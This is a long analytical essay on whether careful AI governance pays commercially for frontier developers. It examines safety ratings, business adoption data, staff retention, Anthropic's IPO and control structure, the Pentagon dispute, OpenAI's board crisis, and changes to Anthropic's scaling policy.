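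Secrecy is another obstacle. Nuclear plants use a few well-known designs, so their owners can let a competitor's engineers look around. When the oil spill commission considered an equivalent of INPO for drilling, the federal regulator warned that companies might not want inspectors to see confidential technology. Frontier developers have more to keep secret, which is why Anthropic cut evidence from METR's study.

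Insurance could reward careful AI developers with lower premiums, as it does nuclear operators that earn better grades. But the nuclear insurer covers losses to the operator's own plant, and the worst AI accidents would mostly hurt other people. Offshore drilling had this gap in 2010. The law capped an operator's liability for most damages at $75 million, while the BP spill cost tens of billions. A large reinsurer told the spill commission that cover was plentiful for most risks except harm to third parties. Askell and colleagues expect that some AI harms could be too large for any company or insurer to cover. Insurers would also need to know which developers are careful before charging them less, so useful insurance probably depends on good audits.

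### Why a careful company asks for shared limits

If care already pays, a company should not need a law to make its rivals careful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that his company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Trent writes more bluntly that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat".

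The oil industry's experience partly supports Karpf's doubt. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the safety standards for drilling and also lobbied for the companies that had to follow them. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". INPO, by contrast, is barred from lobbying for nuclear power, and it pays about as much as the industry does, so it can hire people who understand what they are inspecting. The commission still regarded such a body as a supplement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

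But a company can sincerely believe that care pays and still want rules. In the earlier illustration, where care changed a developer's score by 0.5s − s², the best commercial choice was a safety level of 0.25, which added about 0.06. A developer that thinks the danger calls for 0.6 loses 0.06 by going that far, and falls 0.12 behind a rival that stops at 0.25. If a regulator requires 0.6 of both, neither falls behind. In this example, extra care raises the developer's score only up to 0.25, so the company wants a rule to cover the safety above that level.

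Unlike a uniform minimum, audits could also give a careful company a credible outside grade. That grade would let it charge more than a developer that had only published a framework, or pay less for insurance.

This kind of enforcement makes care profitable but doesn't necessarily give any developer a lasting lead. A minimum standard removes the careful company's disadvantage, and the company benefits from its grades only while its rivals' grades are worse. A developer that has already worked with evaluators would probably meet new rules sooner and more cheaply than one that hasn't, but that head start would shrink as its rivals gained experience with inspectors.

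## Whether customers, staff, investors and governments reward care

If customers, staff and investors already favoured careful companies, a developer could profit from being careful without waiting for regulators to act. Testing this requires a measure of care that does not come from the companies' marketing. The broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI.

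### Safety ratings and commercial rank

The institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire it sent them. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, from F (0) to A (4), and the institute averaged the grades. No company did better than C+.

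*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the index with 2.66, OpenAI second with 2.28 and Google DeepMind third with 2.01. Meta came fourth, followed by two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) gives xAI's score as 0.65 and DeepSeek's as 0.47.

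Two sources help to compare these scores with commercial success. Ramp, which handles businesses' expenses, tracks how many of its American customers pay each AI developer. In *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimated several developers' annual revenue from their recent sales.

| | Safety score (out of 4) | Annual revenue rate, mid-2026 | Share of Ramp's customers paying |
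|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | $47 billion | 34.4% (April) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | $25–33 billion | 32.3% (April) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Not separate from Google's | 4.5% (January) |
| xAI | 0.65 | $3.2 billion | No figure |

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI rank in the same order on safety as on revenue. But three companies can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. A fourth company would lower that to one time in 24, but Google, Meta and Alibaba are hard to add because they make most of their money from other businesses.

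Even a perfect match would not show which caused the other, since a company with more revenue can afford more evaluators and safety researchers. The index also gives credit for disclosure, and eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices.

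Changes over time are more informative than a single ranking. Anthropic also came first in the institute's original index, at the end of 2024. About one in 25 of Ramp's customers paid for Anthropic's products in January 2025, and more than one in three did by April 2026. An unchanged safety rank cannot by itself explain that growth. Steady care could produce a gradual rise in sales if trust accumulates, as Dierickx and Cool argue, but this does not explain why Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers grew by about 11 percentage points between January and March 2026 alone.

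In February Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Business customers' payments that spring showed no sign of objection.

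### What business customers pay for

The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic was below 1% in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that it was 16.7% in December 2025 and 19.5% in January. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that it passed OpenAI's share in April. From December to April, Anthropic's share rose by nearly 18 points and OpenAI's fell by between four and five, so most of Anthropic's new customers had not stopped paying OpenAI.

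Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they have not rejected whichever developer they consider less careful. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) reported that 79% of OpenAI's customers on Ramp also paid for Anthropic. This can't be right, because OpenAI's share was 35.9% of businesses in January, and 79% of that is 28%, while only 19.5% paid Anthropic at all. Almost certainly, 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. In that case, only about 4% of businesses were paying Anthropic and not OpenAI.

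Ramp's data have important limitations. They count how many businesses pay, not how much they spend, and are heavily weighted towards American companies, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out. They also overrepresent early adopters of technology and miss employees who use free tools. Google's share looks very low partly because many businesses get its models with office software they already buy.

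In December 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what large companies spent on language models, up from 24%, while OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27%. The estimate covers only models that companies build into their own software.

These figures don't show why a business chose one developer over another. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed in October, gives its "safety-focused positioning" some of the credit for attracting enterprises. A prospectus has to be accurate, but it is also a sales document, and a company can't observe its customers' motives directly.

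The main rival explanation is that Anthropic's models were better at writing software. Axios reported in February that a new coding product had helped drive adoption. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Rolfes notes that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He puts Anthropic's share of the market for AI coding in large companies at 54%.

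These explanations overlap somewhat. Amodei says Anthropic chose business customers partly because serving them conflicted less with its values. Businesses also care about forms of safety that affect them directly, such as whether a coding agent deletes the wrong files. A buyer who praises a model's reliability may be describing good engineering, careful testing or both.

Safety is easier to separate from quality when the two move in different directions, and the summer of 2026 comes closest to such a period. Anthropic still had the top safety rating in July, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks its models had become less competitive in practical use. He writes that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

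Anthropic's growth slowed in the same months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), citing the amended prospectus, reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Anthropic also added fewer dollars of revenue, $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second, so the slowdown was more than the usual decline in percentage growth as a company gets larger.

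This suggests that business customers responded more to the quality of the models than to the company's safety record. But the evidence covers only one quarter, and Mowshowitz mentions that demand may be weak in the summer. The company also added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue during this difficult period, so it has not lost its customers' trust.

Mowshowitz also attributes the slowdown to customers' objections to the 30-day data retention that Anthropic had introduced with Fable 5 to stop people from getting round its safeguards. This explanation fits less well with the idea that customers reward care. A bank or hospital may have strict rules about where its data can go, so a measure that protected the public made the product worse for them. Demand for models that are safe for the customer's own business can therefore conflict with demand for models that will not help someone attack other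 people.

If care builds loyalty, customers should be slow to leave when a rival offers something better. Analysts disagree about whether they are. Rolfes argues that Anthropic's tools are so deeply embedded in how companies build and check software that a rival's better model will not displace them. He thinks a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs persist. But Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes OpenAI's Codex as a good tool that does the same tasks more cheaply, and calls the cost of switching "minimal".

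The prospectus offers some support for Rolfes. It reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, counting those who left as spending nothing. Total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same period. If the ninefold figure applied to all revenue, those customers would account for roughly three quarters of the current total.

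That is a remarkable rate of expansion, but it only shows that people used the models much more, which doesn't explain why they stayed. An annual measure would also miss a customer who expanded until June and then began moving work to Astra. Even if switching costs do keep customers from leaving, they would do the same for a careless developer with an equally embedded product.

If Ramp is right that Codex was cheaper for the same work, businesses paid Anthropic more than they had to. The premium could reflect better code, trust, habit or the trouble of retraining staff. An experiment could distinguish these explanations, for example by offering buyers models of equal price and quality and telling only some buyers about the developers' safety records. Without such evidence, the claim that customers pay for Anthropic's care in particular is plausible but weakly supported.

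### Whether staff stay for the mission

In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, reported that 80% of employees at Anthropic were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic were eight times as common as moves in the opposite direction.

The second figure may not reflect a preference for Anthropic, because companies' sizes and hiring plans can produce a large ratio even if nobody prefers either employer. Suppose OpenAI has 4,000 employees and Anthropic has 1,000, and a tenth of each leave in a year, so 400 people leave OpenAI and 100 leave Anthropic. Suppose also that leavers spread evenly over 10,000 vacancies across the industry. If each company has 500 of the vacancies, 20 people go from OpenAI to Anthropic and 5 go the other way, a ratio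 of 4 to 1. If Anthropic is growing faster and has 1,000 of them, the ratio becomes 8 to 1.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI was also hiring quickly in 2025, so preference probably explains part of the real ratio. Estimating how much would require dividing the moves by the number of people who could have moved, then adjusting for how many jobs each company was offering.

Growth can also distort retention figures. If a company doubles its staff in a year, half of its employees are recent hires, many of whom are waiting to receive their first shares. Dividing all departures by total staff then makes the company look unusually good at keeping people. Tracking people hired at the same time avoids this problem, and SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) describes measuring retention this way. It left the newer AI companies out of its long-term comparisons because they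 had too little history. Its data come from profiles that people write themselves and may not update for months after leaving a job.

Small groups also make modest gaps unreliable. If SignalFire had followed 100 people at Anthropic and 300 at Google DeepMind, chance alone could easily have moved the difference between their retention rates by nine points either way. The actual difference was two points. If it had also followed 300 people at OpenAI, the 13-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic would be too large to attribute to chance, but something other than culture could still explain it.

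The value of employees' shares is one possible explanation for the difference in retention. Employees typically receive their shares over four years, and those who leave early give up the rest. Between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2025, Anthropic's valuation rose about fifteenfold, from roughly $4 billion to $61.5 billion, and OpenAI's rose about tenfold, while Meta's share price rose less than threefold. New investors' stakes diluted employees' gains at the two private companies, but someone still due $200,000 of Anthropic shares in 2023 could have had well over $1 million at stake by 2025. Anthropic also had the highest retention rate of the three, followed by OpenAI and then Meta.

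Google DeepMind does not fit that pattern. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, rose by less than half over the period, yet DeepMind kept nearly as many people as Anthropic. This weakens the case that share prices explain retention. It also weakens the case that safety culture does, because DeepMind belongs to a large advertising company and has a lower safety rating than either Anthropic or OpenAI. Interesting research, generous pay and a stable employer may be enough to keep staff. SignalFire also points out that large companies have an advantage because a bored engineer can move to another part of the business without resigning.

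Anthropic's 80% retention also looks unexceptional beside the rest of the technology industry. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) estimates that attrition among engineers at twelve large American technology companies is about 9%. If that is an annual rate and every engineer is equally likely to leave, about 83% would remain after two years. New employees usually leave more often than established ones, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. But SignalFire's 2025 study named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in keeping engineers, and most of them did not recruit by promising safe AI.

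In 2026 SignalFire examined how AI developers divide their staff between departments. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere were coming to resemble large technology companies, with similar proportions of staff in sales, marketing and design, though relatively more in recruitment, finance and law. This suggests that commercial growth is pushing developers with very different safety ratings towards the same kind of organisation. It does not measure culture, because companies that divide their staff in the same way can have very different habits.

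Anthropic's mission probably helps it hire some people, since recruits have told Amodei that they chose the company for its interpretability research. The evidence for a general advantage in keeping staff is much weaker. It is mainly that Anthropic retains a larger share of its staff than OpenAI does, and that difference may partly reflect OpenAI's own troubles, such as the dismissal and return of its chief executive in November 2023.

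### What investors paid for

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said attention to safety would make a "gigantic difference" to how AI turns out.

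The price does not show that investors agreed with him. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, describes the price as a sign of broad enthusiasm for AI stocks. The previous record for a share sale belonged to SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion in June and was worth about $1.9 trillion just before Anthropic's listing. SpaceX owns xAI, which has a failing safety grade. That did not deter investors, although they were also buying a rocket and satellite business.

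Anthropic warned investors at length about the dangers of its own products. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of threats to the business in a filing of roughly 300, including the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing still downplays both that danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, the company's lawyers and bankers did not expect investors to pay extra for costly precautions.

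Shareholders have limited reason to reward care. They can lose no more than they invested, while a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. An investor who owns shares in several AI companies might have more reason to reward it, because one company's accident could lower the value of all of them.

A premium or discount for governance would be the difference between Anthropic's valuation and that of an otherwise identical company with ordinary governance. No such company exists, so analysts have to estimate the difference indirectly, for example by comparing how much investors pay per dollar of revenue. On Rolfes's figures from June, Anthropic was valued at 20.5 times its annual revenue rate, OpenAI at 26 to 34 times, and xAI at 78 times. Investors thus seemed to pay the least per dollar of revenue for the company with the best safety rating. At OpenAI's multiples, Anthropic would have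 been worth $1.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion instead of $965 billion.

This apparent discount for care is probably an effect of timing. Anthropic's revenue rate rose from $30 billion in April to $47 billion in late May, and valuations agreed in private funding rounds do not keep up with growth that fast. xAI's valuation was assigned in its merger with SpaceX, and the companies do not all count revenue in the same way.

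Rolfes rates AI companies out of 10 on five qualities, including governance, which counts for 20% of the total. He gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance and 8.2 overall. He expected the governance score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus came out, which would move the total only between 7.7 and 8.3. However, his governance score covers matters such as how simple the company's legal structure is and whether its founders control the votes, so a developer could score well without testing its models. He also doesn't estimate how much any of these things adds to the price.

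Another approach is to watch how a share price reacts to governance news, such as a weakened pledge or a delayed launch. By 4 December Anthropic's shares had traded for only eleven days. They had fallen below the offer price within the first week (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026) and then climbed to about 45% above it. A governance effect of a few per cent would be undetectable amid swings of that size.

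The sale does at least show that investors will put a great deal of money into a company with a public mission, trustees who can choose most of its directors, and founders who hold a slim majority of the other votes. Anthropic's unusual governance did not prevent it from raising the capital that is decisive according to the third position.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The American government is a customer as well as a possible regulator, and in 2026 it punished Anthropic for restricting the use of Claude in a way the company considered responsible. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

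In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, though it said the agreement contained similar limits.

Anthropic's court challenges had mixed results. In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the designation still stood in mid-November.

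The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That ability is part of governance capacity. A developer that can restrict or change a model after selling it can stop misuse, but a military buyer may fear that the developer will restrict or change the model during an operation. A more credible promise to enforce limits gives this kind of customer more reason to worry.

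The direct loss was small for Anthropic, since even the full $200 million would have been about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter alone. The indirect loss could be larger. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies that sell to the Pentagon have the most obvious reason to hesitate. Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, so any lost business was too small to halt its growth.

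The company also seems to have won some sympathy from the public. Within days of Trump's order, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. The company's share of Ramp's customers also grew quickly that spring, but its coding product had taken off shortly before, and the payment data can't separate the product's effect from the dispute's. The app chart is better evidence of a reaction to the dispute, because the rise came so soon after the order and few people download a phone app to write software. But the app is free to download, and its place on the chart reflects a burst of interest over a few days.

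Anthropic's refusal covered only two uses. The safety index's reviewers still criticised the company for "questionable military engagements" and recommended stronger safeguards on military use. The government was therefore penalising a developer that already accepted most military work, which gives other developers a reason to hesitate before refusing even a few uses.

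## Whether good governance survives growth and whether rivals can copy it

A careful developer gains a lasting advantage only if it stays careful as it grows and its rivals do not become equally careful. OpenAI has the longest record on the first condition. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. When they created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, they left the nonprofit's board in control so that investors could not override the mission.

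### OpenAI's board and its staff

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It gave no examples in public. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

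It is unclear how much safety had to do with this, although people often describe it as a defeat for safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

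OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 but could not enforce its decision. Most of the company's value lay in the knowledge of employees who could work elsewhere, and Microsoft had the computers they would need. Those employees came close to taking their tacit knowledge to Microsoft within days, although theories of lasting advantage treat such knowledge as something a rival can't buy.

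Many safety researchers left OpenAI the following year. In July 2023 the company had founded a "Superalignment" team to study how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and then called for his return, led the team with Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team, which reportedly never received the promised computing power. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left.

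OpenAI lost experience through these departures, and a competitor gained some of it. But OpenAI kept some capacity for governance, as it showed two years later when it paused work on Astra.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve the change. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the conversion that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and appoints all its directors. Gioino reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety.

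However, nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so in a dispute they would mostly be overruling themselves. OpenAI's leaders had been willing to give up the nonprofit's control, and it kept that control largely because state officials had influence over the decision.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders saw OpenAI's structure develop while they worked there, and they chose a different one. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had five classes of stock, which separate voting power from the right to profits.

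| | What they decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | Cannot manage the company or set its strategy |
| Seven founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | Lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| Class A shareholders, including the public | 49.9% of the general vote | Cannot outvote the founders |
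| Partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Almost nothing | Vote only where the law requires it |
| Employees (Class E) | Certain protections in the structure | No general vote through these shares |

The founders vote their share as a block, and any four of the seven can decide how (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. So the public could decide a vote only when no four founders agree.

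By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave them with about 2% of the shares and the same 50.1% of the vote. The pledge weakens their motive to put profit first but does not remove it, because 2% of the company was worth about $30 billion at the listing price.

The trust looks stronger on paper, since four directors are a majority of the board. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, but Zinner mentions no right for the committee to refuse a candidate. The trust can have five trustees and had four at the listing: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve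 and a physicist.

The trust acts mainly by choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management. The trust could not itself order a launch to stop, so it would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them.

In 2026 the trust was slow to use even its power to choose directors. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that his seat was still empty in early October. During those months the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust was meant to check the founders, but it let its majority lapse while the company was preparing the largest share sale in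 history.

Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

The founders can overrule the trust in some circumstances. Mowshowitz, who read the relevant parts of the prospectus closely, concludes that they can do so if the employees agree. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust is "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, given who its members are. They could probably recognise a chief executive who misled them, but they would need help judging whether a model was safe to train.

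For now, how careful Anthropic is depends mainly on seven founders who have worked together for more than five years. This protects the company's habits from impatient shareholders but gives outsiders little protection if the founders change their minds.

### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Jesse Fried, a Harvard Law School professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, doubt that guardians like Anthropic's trustees do much good. Their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) argues that people with the power to override investors for the sake of a mission can harm the investors and also defeat the mission. Gioino interviewed Fried about the paper.

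Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 this board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold pension holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

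Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. He says the directors who removed Altman did not trust him to lead a safe company, yet Altman is still there and the board members who cared about safety are gone.

The financial half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Three days after the Ben & Jerry's announcement, Unilever warned that rising costs would squeeze its profit margin. Its shares fell about 5% that day, and fell again in January 2022 when investors learned of its failed bid for a large consumer health business. The boycott surely hurt, but it can't explain the whole decline. Fried says only that OpenAI's board put investors at risk, which is true, but they did not lose money. The company was worth about $86 billion in the share sale after the crisis and $500 billion by October 2025.

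Fried and Reiter also have very few cases, since they count only three companies that ever gave such guardians power over investors, and Anthropic's guardians have not yet had a public fight with anyone. A broader definition would include Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company that has prospered while a charitable foundation has long held most of the votes. That foundation also owns about a quarter of the shares, so it loses money when the company does. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no such stake in Unilever, and Anthropic's trustees have none in Anthropic. This makes the trustees harder to bribe, but it also means they lose no money if they make a costly mistake.

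Evidence from ordinary founder control is mildly reassuring. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Insulating leaders from shareholders evidently does not ruin most companies. But founders of unusually promising companies are the ones who can demand shares with extra votes, so Ritter's figures don't show that the votes helped.

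The evidence better supports Fried and Reiter's other claim, that guardians can lose by using their power. Ben & Jerry's directors had the formal power to overrule Unilever, but Unilever owned the business and found a way around them. OpenAI's directors could overrule Altman until the staff sided with him. In both cases the guardians had no ally that the other side needed.

In June, before the listing, Fried called Anthropic's version the better design because a supermajority of investors could dissolve the trust, so trustees would avoid going too far. In October, loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. If Mowshowitz reads the final structure correctly, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust. They may share more of the trust's aims than investors would, but they are also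 the people the trust is supposed to watch.

Rivals have been slow to copy any of this. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, each founded an AI company after leaving, and Gioino reports that neither company adopted guardians. xAI registered as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped the status the next year. Anthropic's structure therefore easily passes Barney's test of rarity. But competitors could copy it for the cost of legal fees, and they have probably chosen not to because they doubt it is worth having.

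### What Anthropic promised, and what it changed

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and not to resume until the safeguards were adequate. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic also promised to define the next level before training a model that reached the current one.

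Anthropic later dropped the promise to define levels in advance. In May 2025, it narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. The October 2024 version of its policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards.

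In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the expensive safeguards are in the second group. In place of those safeguards, it added regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals, and outside review of some reports.

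Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests rarely show clearly whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments had not produced the rules the company had hoped for in 2023. Some of its planned safeguards, such as protection against theft by the most capable states, were probably beyond any single company. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

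Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode sees the change as a retreat. His complaints, which Mowshowitz reprints, include the loss of the promise to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot show that the risk is acceptable. He also objects that Anthropic created a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", which he says contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. In a long reply in October 2026, Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its strict safeguards against biological weapons.

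The racing model supports Anthropic's point about less careful rivals, but the company already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Gibbons and Henderson's account predicts that people break informal promises when the gain from doing so rises, and the gain from staying in the race had risen greatly by 2026. As with the longer testing interval in 2024, the text alone does not show whether Anthropic had learned something or just loosened a commitment.

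Anthropic's behaviour after it removed the pledge is more informative. Within two months, it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, and in November it delayed a training run. So the company was still sometimes willing to wait, though it no longer promised to. Outsiders could also check the new risk reports. According to Mowshowitz, METR criticised one report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

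However, the revisions were damaging for a company that wants to profit from trust. A pledge reassures customers and regulators only if they expect the company to keep it when that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has replaced one central promise, so it has to rely more on its record and less on its promises. Customers and regulators have further reason for caution because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company that believes this will find it hard to delay that work for long.

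### Culture at more than 5,000 people

Anthropic names its culture as one of its core advantages in its prospectus. It describes "a low-ego, truth-seeking environment" where capability and safety reinforce each other, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). However, three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff.

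Growth alone can cause this. Suppose a company doubles its staff every year and keeps 80% of its people for at least two years, as SignalFire found Anthropic did. Two years ago it had a quarter of its present staff, and 80% of those remain, so only 20% of its employees have been there for at least two years. At a company growing by 20% a year with the same retention, the figure is 56%. New employees learn what really happens to people who raise problems by watching colleagues do it, and in the fast-growing company most of those colleagues have been there for less than two years.

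Most of Anthropic's early staff were also people already worried about AI. A company can't fill thousands of jobs in sales, finance and engineering with such people alone, so some dilution of the early culture was probably unavoidable.

Five people's accounts can't show how far it has gone. The three former employees may have left because they were unhappy, and Nolan does not compare the five accounts with a survey of current staff. The most public case is also ambiguous. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and denounced the company's safety practices as reckless. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that several colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly endorsed his concerns. Their agreement is a bad sign about the practices, but employees who expect punishment do not usually criticise their employer under their own names, so the habit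 of speaking up seems to have survived.

Staff at other developers were also pressing their employers. Researchers at OpenAI told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's policy follows from how fast its technology is advancing.

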